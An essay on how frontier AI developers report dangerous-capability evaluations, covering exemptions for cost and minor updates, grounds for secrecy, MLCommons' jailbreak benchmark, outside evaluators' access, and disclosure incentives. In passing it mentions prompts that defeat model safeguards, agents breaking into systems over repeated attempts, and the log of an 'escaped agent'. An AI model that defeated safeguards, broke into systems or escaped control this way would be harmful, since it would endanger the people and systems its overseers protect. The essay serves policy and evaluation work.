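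3. the company knows of no other difference, for example in design or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

The older model must normally have gone through the full assessment, and the company must know enough about how that model works. A company that qualifies need not hire outside evaluators for that risk or give outsiders free access to the new model after release. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company need not publish summaries. It must still explain to the AI Office how the new model meets the conditions.

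This exemption for minor updates is sensible and better than one based on cost, because it applies where the missing test would probably have revealed nothing new. A model that qualifies this way has skipped parts of the full assessment, so it apparently cannot serve as the reference for exempting another model. That should stop a company from using the exemption for a long chain of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last.

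The weakest part of the exemption is the comparison of benchmark scores. If two models both answer 98% of a biology test correctly, the newer one may be far more capable, but scores so close to the maximum can't show the difference. Companies also don't need a full assessment for a reference model that went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped, which is a long time when the newer model is already on sale.

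### Sharing the cost, and testing less often

To address the expense of repeating trials, METR proposes that developers keep running cheap benchmarks for every release while a joint programme, funded by the companies or government institutes, runs an in-depth trial about twice a year. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is cheap. Two trials a year at $1.9 million each would cost 15 developers about $253,000 apiece. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers, which should make such an arrangement easier to organise.

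A shared trial gives a less precise result for each model. If organisers split 153 volunteers among five models and a control group, each group has about 25 people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Letting volunteers use any of the models keeps the groups larger, but then organisers can't tell which model helped.

Governments can also fund shared tests. The UK's AI Security Institute funds the repository that Abbas and colleagues maintain, which holds more than 70 evaluations that anyone can run. But contributors who check a new entry often run only 10% to 20% of its tasks, or as many as $100 will cover, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss rare but important cases. They also warn of a monoculture, in which developers who all rely on the same tests share the same blind spots.

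Testing on a fixed schedule also leaves gaps. Companies launched four new frontier models during the Active Site trial. METR accepts such gaps only when a company can correct its mistakes, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers. A company can't recall weights once the public has downloaded them, so an open-weight developer would need the trial's result before release. The small developers with the best claim to financial relief are often the ones whose mistakes can't be reversed, so publicly funding their tests would be better than exempting them.

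Reports can also follow a schedule, like the quarterly summaries of internal risk under the state laws. But a model that goes into use the day after a filing could go unmentioned for three months. Delaney and colleagues would close this gap by requiring a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. To save effort, they would generally limit reports to the most capable or riskiest model in use.

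### Misuse and the most expensive tests

The case for an exemption is weakest for misuse, because the most expensive tests are often those that measure help with weapons or attacks. A written quiz can test whether a model knows how to grow a virus, but testing whether it can help a beginner do so takes a laboratory and many volunteers. METR expects it to be even harder to test whether AI helps teams of experts, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. An exemption for every evaluation costing more than $1 million would have covered the Active Site trial but left coding benchmarks subject to the full reporting duty.

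A cheap test can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt. If the test allows only one attempt, the agent will fail nine times out of ten. An attacker who uses the agent to make 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting in. Technical faults have the same effect. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail without any visible error, and people reading the score will then attribute the failure to the model.

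The amount a developer spends on a test should depend on what an attacker could spend, regardless of the developer's revenue. The Code follows this principle by requiring testers to get at least as much out of a model as the people likely to misuse it could. If a rule capped testing at $10,000, the tests could miss what a criminal gang with $50,000 could do with the model.

Cheap tests sometimes overstate risk instead. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on questions about their own specialities, so many people expected novices with AI to do much better in the laboratory. The trial's results surprised most of the experts and professional forecasters who had made predictions, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. A developer that had skipped the trial might have kept safeguards that were stricter than necessary and frustrated biologists doing legitimate work. The trial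 may have understated the danger somewhat, since 40% of the participants never uploaded a photograph to get the models' help with an experiment.

These cases suggest that a cheap test can replace an expensive one when the model does badly on it. If a model fails an easy biology quiz even after testers have tried hard to help it pass, a laboratory trial would add little, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to guide a beginner through the work. The Code accepts a less advanced method where it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Once a model outscores the experts, the quiz can no longer do that, and the expensive trial becomes worth running. An exemption based on cost would ignore whether the quiz had ruled out the risk.

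### The incentive to skip tests

Suppose a law requires developers to report the evaluations they complete but does not require them to run any. A developer is considering a $2 million uplift study and thinks there is a 20% chance of an alarming result. The findings would be worth $5 million to the developer in avoided lawsuits and better safeguards. But if it had to report an alarming result, the authority would delay the release, which would cost $40 million. The expected cost of reporting is 20% of $40 million, or $8 million.

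| Rule | Developer's gain if it runs the study | Gain if it skips the study | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $3 million | $0 | Runs it, and can hide the result |
| Must report completed studies | −$5 million | $0 | Skips it |
| Must also disclose a skipped study, which costs $1 million in lost trust | −$5 million | −$1 million | Skips it |
| Authority treats a skipped study as an alarming result | −$5 million | −$40 million | Runs it |

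In this example, the reporting duty leads the developer to skip the study, so the information it was meant to reveal is never produced. A cost exemption would make things worse by giving the developer a respectable excuse. The developer could truthfully say that the study costs $2 million, even though its main reason for skipping the study is the $8 million it expects to lose by reporting.

Requiring developers to disclose which evaluations they skipped is still worthwhile. If readers know that a company has run a test, they will take its silence about the result as bad news, so the company has a reason to publish a good one. Readers can't draw that conclusion if the company may never have run the test, and disclosure removes this doubt at almost no cost. But as the table shows, disclosure changes the developer's choice only if customers, insurers or regulators care enough to make skipping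 a test more expensive than running it.

Treating every missing test as an alarming result would be too harsh on a developer whose model plainly poses little danger. The Code has a milder rule for companies that can't find qualified outside evaluators. They may go ahead without them if they began looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and if they account for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. A legislature could apply a similar rule to tests that are too expensive. A developer that had tried the cheaper methods and sought public funding could skip a trial, but it would have to keep the safeguards it would need if the trial had gone badly.

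The duty to report also has to cover pilots and unfinished studies. Otherwise, a developer that sees worrying figures halfway through a trial could stop it and truthfully say that it has no final result. It could also run a small pilot, dislike the outcome and claim that it can't afford the full study. Developers should have to tell the authority when they begin a major evaluation, what it will measure and how much they expect to spend. The authority would then know which results to expect, and a developer that stopped a study early would have to explain why and hand over its findings so far.

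## Evaluations kept confidential to prevent misuse

A developer that has paid for a sensitive evaluation may still object that reporting it would help criminals cause the harm it describes. This is a strong argument against publishing every detail, but a much weaker one against filing the report with an authority that keeps it private. The argument's strength also depends on what kind of secret the developer is protecting.

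### Five grounds for secrecy

Developers and governments usually give one of five reasons for keeping an evaluation secret.

| Ground | Example | Who should not see it | Does it block filing with an authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Prompts that led a model to explain how to grow a virus | Criminals and hostile states | Only if the authority's files might leak |
| Test questions that lose their worth | Unpublished questions in a biology quiz | Developers, whose models could learn the answers | No, if the authority keeps them to itself |
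| Trade secrets | How the developer trained the model | Competitors | Companies may say so, for fear of leaks |
| Third parties' data | Volunteers' records, or passwords an agent stole | Almost everyone | Sometimes, though removing the data usually solves it |
| Classified information | A secret government threshold for dangerous models | Anyone without a security clearance | Yes, unless the authority has cleared staff |

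Classification is the only form of confidentiality that inherently prevents a developer from reporting information to a regulator, because passing classified information to someone without a clearance can be a crime. A developer that learned a classified threshold from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic-intelligence service, could not include it in a report to California's Office of Emergency Services unless the office had staff with clearances. But the US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a developer can't withhold its own virus study from a regulator by calling it a matter of national security.

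Evaluators keep test questions private mainly to stop developers from training on them, rather than to keep them from criminals. A model trained on the questions in a biology quiz will score well whether or not it can do the biology, which makes the quiz useless. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a common precaution. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has written more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language for its general safety test. It publishes some of them for practice and keeps the official test set private. A regulator trains no models, so it can safely hold such questions as long as it doesn't show them to developers.

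Disclosing a trade secret to a regulator harms the developer only if a competitor then obtains it, and drug regulators routinely hold companies' manufacturing secrets in confidence. Third parties' data needs more care. The log of an escaped agent may contain passwords from a company it broke into, though the developer can usually delete them before filing. The developer may also have promised the owner of a licensed test not to show anyone the questions, but a legislature can override that promise by making the filing compulsory.

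The grounds for secrecy also expire at different times. A prompt that defeats a safeguard becomes harmless once the developer has fixed the weakness in every copy of the model, and a test question no longer needs protection once the test is retired. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous may never become safe to publish. A developer should have to state its ground for withholding something, because the ground determines when the secrecy should end.

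### What an attacker learns from a report

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The hazard can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, from a general idea that somebody else could develop, or from drawing attention to public information that an attacker would otherwise have overlooked. The score, method, prompts and transcripts in an evaluation report differ a good deal in how much they would help an attacker.

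Published scores help attackers mainly by showing them which model to choose. If one of eight open-weight models gives usable help with a dangerous task 30% of the time and the other seven do so 5% of the time, an attacker who chooses at random gets help about 8% of the time on average. An attacker who has read the scores can choose the model that helps most often and get help 30% of the time.

How much a published comparison helps attackers depends on whether they could have found the weakest model themselves. Someone writing malicious software can try all eight models and see within minutes which program runs. A novice who wants to grow a virus can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one without a laboratory and weeks of work, so the comparison saves that person much more work. This is a reason to be more careful with detailed biology scores than with coding scores. A statement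 that a model has crossed a company's danger threshold reveals less than a ranking but still lets customers and officials know that the model needs strong safeguards.

Descriptions of methods vary more in how much they could help an attacker. Testers can safely disclose that five virologists marked the answers, that each question was run ten times, or that the model's safeguards were switched off. But if they retrained the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, publishing the exact method would show others how to do the same to any open-weight model of similar design. Disclosing how much effort the testers needed can also help an attacker. For example, an attacker who learns that an agent broke into a system on its fortieth attempt has reason to continue after ten failures.

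Reusing a prompt that gets around a safeguard takes no skill, because an attacker can copy and paste it. A company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to block the prompt within days of learning about it, but nobody can force a fix onto copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Transcripts are the most dangerous part because they contain the model's answers. An expert's marks beside those answers increase the danger, because a novice can use them to see which advice to trust. But reviewers also need the transcripts most. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the agent leaderboard mentioned earlier, explains that a check of the final result can miss a serious error. An agent may book the right flight but make a bad mistake along the way, which only the full record of its steps would show.

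If a developer publishes its biology results when they are reassuring and redacts them when they are alarming, an attacker can identify the dangerous models from the redactions. To avoid this, the developer should decide which details to withhold before it runs the test and withhold the same ones whatever the outcome.

### What the laws allow developers to withhold

California's rule allows redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, among other things. It covers most of the five grounds but does not mention test questions that would lose their value if published. To withhold such questions, a developer would have to call them a trade secret or argue that publishing them would endanger the public. New York's law follows California's closely, so developers there can expect to redact on much the same grounds.

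Developers may redact documents they publish, but this permission does not cover the incident reports they file. The state does not automatically receive the unredacted version of a published document, because the developer only has to keep it on file. Transcripts from a virus study could therefore lawfully stay inside the company, even though an official with the right expertise could read them without making them public.

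The confidential summaries of risk from internal use result from a late change to SB 53. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, amendments removed these risk assessments from the public-disclosure requirements.

California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but officials may share them within government. In California, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. They must first consider the risks to the developer's trade secrets and cybersecurity, to public safety and to national security. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's Department of Financial Services may send reports to other government bodies at its discretion and will produce a yearly report from 2028. Neither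 state lists rival companies as recipients, although their engineers might be able to repair the same flaw at once.

The EU separates filing from publishing more clearly. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep confidential what companies tell them, including trade secrets. They may ask only for data they strictly need, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion reduces what hackers could steal, but it destroys old files investigators might want to compare with a new incident.

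Under the Code of Practice, a company may redact the report it files with the AI Office only where national security law requires it. Any summary the company publishes can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. This division is close to right, since four of the five grounds for withholding information limit only what the public sees. Its main weakness is that the Code often requires no public summary.

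### The classified American benchmarks

The United States has also created evaluations that are secret from the start. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 told the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models within 60 days. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting other officials.

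Developers can volunteer a model for this assessment during development. If the model is covered, the government's early access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Under the order, that access must meet requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and "insider-risk", the danger that someone with authorised access will steal or misuse the model. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmarking process does not include biology, and the order does not require anyone to publish a result.

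There are good reasons to classify the test's tasks and results. A hostile government that knew which attacks the NSA tries could train a model to fail at those and succeed at others, and a list of tasks that current models can't do would show America's enemies where defenders feel safe. These reasons are weaker for the rules of the process, such as who is covered and how long a review takes.

The White House has also kept the rules themselves from the public. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), officials said in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the voluntary framework for companies was not classified but would stay unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents. The government replied on 30 October that it was withholding all 30 records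 it had found, which totalled 60 pages (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

The withheld records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under three Freedom of Information Act exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged material such as officials' internal advice. Using the exemption for classified information seems inconsistent with the August statement that the framework was unclassified. The government also said that it could not reasonably separate out and release any part of the 60 pages.

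*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a better boundary, borrowed from export controls. For decades the government has published the technical limits, such as key lengths and processor speeds, above which encryption or computer hardware needs review, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish a computing or capability threshold for AI and keep secret the attacks they use in testing. A public threshold would let companies know whether to expect a review, and would let outsiders notice if officials had excused a favoured company. Developers could also keep their models just below the threshold, so officials would need the power to review a model under it when they had reason to worry.

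Secrecy has affected ordinary government testing too. In a 26 June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its findings. Budd, a North Carolina Republican, accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed to secure critical systems, but pointed out that the centre had published serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, helping American businesses avoid them. Customers choosing a model can use such a warning without seeing the attack that exposed the weakness.

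### STREAM: leaving details out and having someone else check them

Chemical and biological tests have a more workable model for partial secrecy. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for reporting benchmark results in these fields, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profit groups. A developer that follows it answers up to 28 questions, some of them alternatives, under six headings:

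1. what threat the test is relevant to, and what result would confirm or rule out a dangerous capability;
2. how many questions it has, and how people or a model marked the answers;
3. which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, and how they drew out its best performance;
4. how well the model did, over how many runs and with what uncertainty;
5. how well people did on the same test, or another comparison if that isn't feasible;
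6. what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and who disagreed.

Most of the answers would not help an attacker. The obvious exceptions are the example question with the model's response, which the standard lists under its first heading, and a detailed account of how testers got the model to perform at its best.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and then include a statement from that body in the report. The standard marks the questions most likely to need this procedure, and developers may use it for other questions if they reasonably believe that disclosure would be against the public interest.

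For example, a developer might publish that a model answered 71% of 300 virology questions correctly over five runs, that experts averaged 40%, and that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards. It would withhold the questions. An institute would read the questions and a sample of the answers, then state that the questions test practical skills as well as textbook knowledge, that the marking was sound, and that nothing in the withheld material contradicts the summary. Readers would still not see the questions, but they would know far more than they could from the developer's word alone.

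A statement that says only "We have reviewed the redacted material" tells readers almost nothing, since the reviewer may have found the material alarming. A useful statement would specify which claims the reviewer checked, which it could not check, and whether it disagreed with any of the developer's conclusions. STREAM also has a narrow scope. It improves how a test is reported, not the test itself, so a developer could describe a weak test in full detail. It is also written mainly for benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies such as the virus study.

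The risk of misuse explains only a small part of what developers currently leave out of their evaluation reports. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published evaluation results of all kinds and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as how much randomness the testers allowed in the model's answers or the maximum answer length. When a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same test, the outside group had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developer none. Knowing the maximum answer length would not help a terrorist, so a developer can't cite misuse as its reason for omitting it.

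### Why MLCommons withheld some of its results

In October 2026, MLCommons had to decide how much to disclose about its new benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Its staff had tested eight open-weight systems on eleven kinds of harmful request, including those about weapons of mass destruction and child sexual exploitation.

They published each system's overall grade and a measure of how much its safety declined under attack. They also published results for each kind of harm and each broad class of attack, but only averaged over all eight systems. They withheld the prompts, the code, the names of the specific attacks, some details of the automated marking, and each system's results for each kind of harm. A reader can therefore learn that a system is weak overall, or that models in general are weak on weapons, but not which system to choose for help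 with a weapon.

Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible because nobody can recall a published result. They judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than its typical harm. For each category, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the content had any lawful use, how sophisticated the likely attackers were, and whether attackers mainly lacked information or materials. The last factor matters because another set of instructions adds little danger if a criminal already knows how to make a weapon but can't obtain the materials.

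MLCommons has different plans for the two most serious categories. For weapons of mass destruction, it does not expect ever to publish anything more detailed than the average across all systems. It gave child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny because that is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts advised that results for individual systems would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them. It could reach that decision only by asking the people who would use the results, which a developer deciding alone might not do.

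In this release, however, MLCommons withheld the detailed results for every category, for a reason unrelated to misuse. A member organisation had suggested that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, and MLCommons adopted that condition but could not yet meet it. Its automated marker made more mistakes than the target allowed, and each category had only 24 original prompts. If a system failed on 6 of 24 independent questions, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 45%. Publishing "25%" would risk damaging one company and reassuring another's customers over a difference that could be due to chance.

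Concern about accuracy is a fair reason to delay publishing a result, but lawmakers should treat it separately from the risk of misuse. A developer can make an imprecise result more precise by running more questions, and can publish it with a wide margin of error in the meantime. If imprecision were grounds for secrecy, a company would benefit from keeping its tests of dangerous capabilities small.

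MLCommons keeps all the withheld evidence, including prompts, answers and marks, for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Scrutiny has been modest so far, with one member organisation reviewing how MLCommons carried out the attacks, but somebody can examine the evidence if a company disputes its grade. Maple and colleagues hold that outsiders should be able to check such claims against retained evidence instead of relying only on a developer's assurance.

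MLCommons had less of a conflict of interest than a developer would, because it was deciding whether to publish information that could embarrass other companies' products. A developer applying the same careful test to its own model would have a commercial interest in concluding that the worst realistic harm from publication was severe, since that would justify keeping the evaluation confidential.

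### Graded access for outside evaluators

Checking someone else's evaluation may require access to the model as well as the report. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides model access into three levels, to help define the "appropriate" access that the EU Code requires for outside evaluators.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
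|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it prompts and read its answers | Very little | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internal signals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word | A substantial amount | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Examine its internal workings in full and retrain it | Nearly everything relevant | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

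Evaluators also get different amounts of time, from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo, a research company, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An evaluator with so little time can easily miss one of the model's abilities, and the public may then be reassured when the evaluator reports nothing.

Each level of access to a model exposes more secrets than the one below it. A skilled evaluator can work out details of a model's size and design from its next-word probabilities. Someone who can retrain the model and inspect its safety filters learns how to defeat those filters, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to carry out an attack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

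Charnock and colleagues consider serious leaks unlikely and think companies can reduce the risk with ordinary precautions. Evaluators can work through an interface that allows certain analyses without giving them the model's weights. The developer can issue accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what the job requires, and log everything they open. For the most sensitive documents, evaluators can visit a reading room and leave their phones outside. The support for these measures comes mostly from experience in other industries, such as banking and pharmaceuticals, but AI evaluators are attractive targets for foreign intelligence services. Still, the developer's own employees already have much of the same access, and they far outnumber evaluators.

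Graded access would also help with reports. A government specialist could read a virus study's transcripts in the developer's reading room and take away only notes that both sides agreed were safe. The government would keep no copy of the transcripts on its servers.

### Whether the risk of misuse supports an exemption

People draw opposite conclusions from the danger of misuse. Those who want to exempt sensitive evaluations from reporting can argue as follows.

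1. A full report on a dangerous capability contains details that would help an attacker.
2. Reporting the evaluation would put those details in attackers' hands.
3. The harm would outweigh any good that other readers could do with the report.

The first premise is true of transcripts, working prompts and some methods, but mostly false of the remaining contents. The second assumes that filing a report makes it public. If a developer sends its virus study to a regulator that keeps the details secret, attackers get them only if that secrecy fails. The third premise is right about publishing the transcripts but wrong about publishing the fact that the study took place, who ran it and whether the model crossed a danger threshold. The argument therefore justifies leaving certain details out of the public version, but not concealing the whole evaluation or withholding the details from a regulator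 that can protect them.

An exemption for anything sensitive would also mean that the regulator hears mainly about models that need no attention. A developer will gladly publish a study finding that its model gives novices no help with dangerous tasks, because the study contains little to hide. If the study finds that the model helps them a great deal, the transcripts are dangerous and the developer has its strongest case for secrecy.

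The argument against exempting sensitive tests also rests on the danger of misuse. These tests give the earliest warning of it, and people outside the company could act on that warning only if they heard about it. The June executive order offers some support, because it also told agencies to form a clearinghouse through which government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Software defenders have long told the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else.

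This second argument is stronger, but it has limits. A report adds less when the developer is itself the party best able to act, as it may be if the response is to tighten safeguards or delay a release. Outsiders also need different amounts of detail. A hospital planner needs to know only that biological risk has risen, while a company that sells synthetic DNA might need to know which materials the model advised novices to order, because it could not tell from a score which customer orders to look for. A duty to warn those who can act would justify sending that company a confidential notice, but not publishing the list.

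Excessive secrecy also does harm when an evaluation's results are reassuring. If Active Site had kept its trial confidential, nobody outside the organization could have used the result to argue for looser limits on biologists.

### Files that leak or lie unread

Developers still have a serious objection. Even if filing differs from publishing in principle, an authority may lose its files to hackers or a dishonest employee. It may also ignore them, in which case the company has taken a risk for nothing.

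The two problems are best weighed together. Suppose that the details of an evaluation are worth $5 million if a competent official reads them, but cause $100 million of expected harm if an attacker obtains them. The hypothetical probabilities below illustrate how much the balance of benefit and harm depends on the authority.

| Who receives the details | Chance that a competent official reads them | Added chance that an attacker gets them | Expected value |
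|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | −$95 million |
| A secure authority with enough staff | 90% | 1% | $3.5 million |
| A secure authority with too few staff | 20% | 1% | $0 |
| A careless authority with enough staff | 90% | 5% | −$0.5 million |

Filing the full report is worthwhile only if the authority has both good security and competent readers, but a careless authority does not justify a complete exemption. If the developer in the last row left out the prompts and transcripts, the report might be worth $3 million to a competent reader and do $2 million of harm if it leaked, giving it an expected value of $2.6 million. The developer could show the prompts and transcripts to an official in person.

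Only the added risk of a leak counts against filing, because the developer already keeps the details on its own servers. But if 15 developers file with one central office, a single break-in exposes all of them. Sending each file to two authorities would make it more likely that somebody reads it, but would also create another place to steal it from. One well-run recipient is therefore better than several mediocre ones. If each authority has a 60% chance of reading a file and a 2% chance of leaking it, one recipient is worth $1 million on the figures above and two are worth only about $0.2 million.

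Good security would mean keeping the most hazardous material off networks, recording who opens each file, screening staff, and deleting transcripts once a reviewer has written up the findings. A short, harmless record of those findings should stay on file so officials can compare models from year to year.

The risk that files will go unread is at least as serious in the United States. According to the Associated Press, the federal testing centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A developer might reasonably doubt that the centre would read a long technical file carefully.

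The remedy would be cheap by the industry's standards. If 15 developers each filed four sensitive evaluations a year, and two specialists spent a week on each, the reading would take 4,800 hours a year, or two to three full-time jobs. Three specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $750,000, which is 7.5% of the centre's budget. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, as it would be for readers of incident reports.

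Until an authority has its own specialists, outside bodies could hold and read the evidence. These could include the external auditors that signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire, although companies have some influence over auditors they choose and pay. Whoever receives a file should have to confirm within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, that a named specialist has read it, and tell the developer what questions it raised. If the deadline passes without an answer, the developer could take the file to another approved reader. A yearly count of missed deadlines would show the legislature if it was paying to store files that nobody read.

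## Who decides that an exemption applies

Outsiders can't tell whether a developer is withholding a transcript because it would help criminals or because it is embarrassing. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what readers conclude when information is withheld, and their models show why it matters who decides whether a developer may withhold it.

### What readers infer from silence

Suppose many developers have each tested how safe their model is, with results spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each can prove its result for free but cannot lie about it, and customers pay more for a model they believe is safer. If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume the average, 0.5, so developers with better results would publish them. Customers would then know that the unpublished results lie below 0.5 and average 0.25, so developers above 0.25 would publish too. This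 continues until every developer has published except the one with the worst result, which has nothing to gain by publishing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a cost of disclosure. In Verrecchia's model the cost is what competitors gain from the information, so the same mathematics covers both expense and trade secrets. Let c be the cost, and suppose that developers with results below a line t stay silent. Customers value the silent models at their average, t/2. A developer exactly on the line gets t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it doesn't, and it is indifferent when

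t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If c is 0.1, the lowest fifth of developers stay silent, and customers value their models at 0.1. On average, this kind of silence doesn't mislead customers, because they know roughly what it means.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the inference breaks down when readers can't tell whether a silent company has anything to report. Suppose disclosure is free again, but 25 of 100 developers never ran the test, for reasons unrelated to safety. The other 75 have results. A developer with a poor result can now hide among the 25, and it will do so whenever its result is below what customers assume about the silent group. The line settles at one third. Another 25 developers therefore hide their results, and customers value all 50 silent models at 0.33. If a share q of developers have a result, the line is

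t = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q))

If even one developer in 100 honestly has nothing to report, that creates enough doubt about why a developer is silent that nine of the others can stay silent too.

An unexplained exemption creates the same doubt even if every developer ran the test. If the law lets a quarter of developers withhold their results because of cost or secrecy, without having to declare an exemption, those with the worst results can stay silent and pass for exempt. This hurts the developers that are truly exempt, because customers value their models at 0.33 when their true average is 0.5. They would gain from a rule that required every developer to declare its exemptions and someone to check them. Declarations alone would achieve little, because a developer with bad results could claim an exemption as easily as it could stay silent.

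These models assume conditions that AI developers mostly don't meet, such as readers being able to catch a lie. In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic stated that none of the 16 employees it had surveyed believed its Claude Opus 4.6 model met a threshold for automating junior researchers' work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found from private correspondence that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. The statement may have been an honest mistake, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it, but no ordinary reader could have discovered the problem.

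The models also depend on the assumption that readers penalize companies that withhold results. A company buying a coding assistant has little reason to pay less because the developer withheld a virus study, and the people the virus might kill aren't customers. Readers also disagree about which results are good. A high score on a hacking test worries a regulator but may attract an investor. And a developer can choose not to run a test, whereas the companies in the simplest model already have their results. Since readers won't reliably penalize developers for withholding results, someone else has to decide when withholding them is acceptable.

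### Five possible deciders

| Who decides | Knowledge of the case | Speed | Bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Little | Months or years | Open to lobbying, but doesn't know who will claim | Low for each case |
| Regulator, by general rule | Moderate, from consulting many developers | Months | May grow close to the industry or too fond of secrecy | Moderate, paid mostly once |
| Regulator, case by case | Good, if it sees the full record | Days or weeks, if it has staff | The same, and harder for outsiders to see | High for each case |
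| Developer alone | Best on its own facts, poor on outsiders' needs | Immediate | Strong interest in hiding bad results | Lowest |
| Developer, subject to audit | The same, with a second reader | Immediate, with later correction | The same, but an auditor can expose it | Auditor's fees and staff time |

A legislature is well suited to setting limits that shouldn't depend on the facts of a case, such as which grounds for secrecy are valid and which duties allow no exemptions, but poorly suited to judging whether a particular method for disabling a model's safeguards is safe to publish.

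A regulator that can make rules can fill in such details as it learns. New York has the clearest power to do this. As the law firm Wiley notes, the final RAISE Act gives rule-making authority to DIGIT, the new office that receives developers' reports. The office may adopt whatever regulations it needs to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It could plausibly use that power to specify how a developer must justify a redaction, though not to contradict the statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower power to accept an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's. The California statute itself sets the incident categories and grounds for redaction. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk without a new act of Parliament.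 Congress could move many of these decisions to the federal government by passing the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits and an emergency authority, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Deciding exemptions from evaluation reporting case by case need not take much staff time. If 15 developers each make four claims a year and a specialist spends two days on each claim, the work takes 120 days, a little over half of one person's working year. Case-by-case decisions are much less practical for incidents, because a developer with 72 hours to report can't wait for a ruling on whether it has to. The law therefore has to specify in advance which incidents are exempt.

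An authority that decides individual cases also needs the power to enforce its decisions. Without that power, it can comment on an exemption but can't refuse one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one. Outside the EU, none had a binding requirement for model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the public bodies set up to evaluate models could act on what they found.

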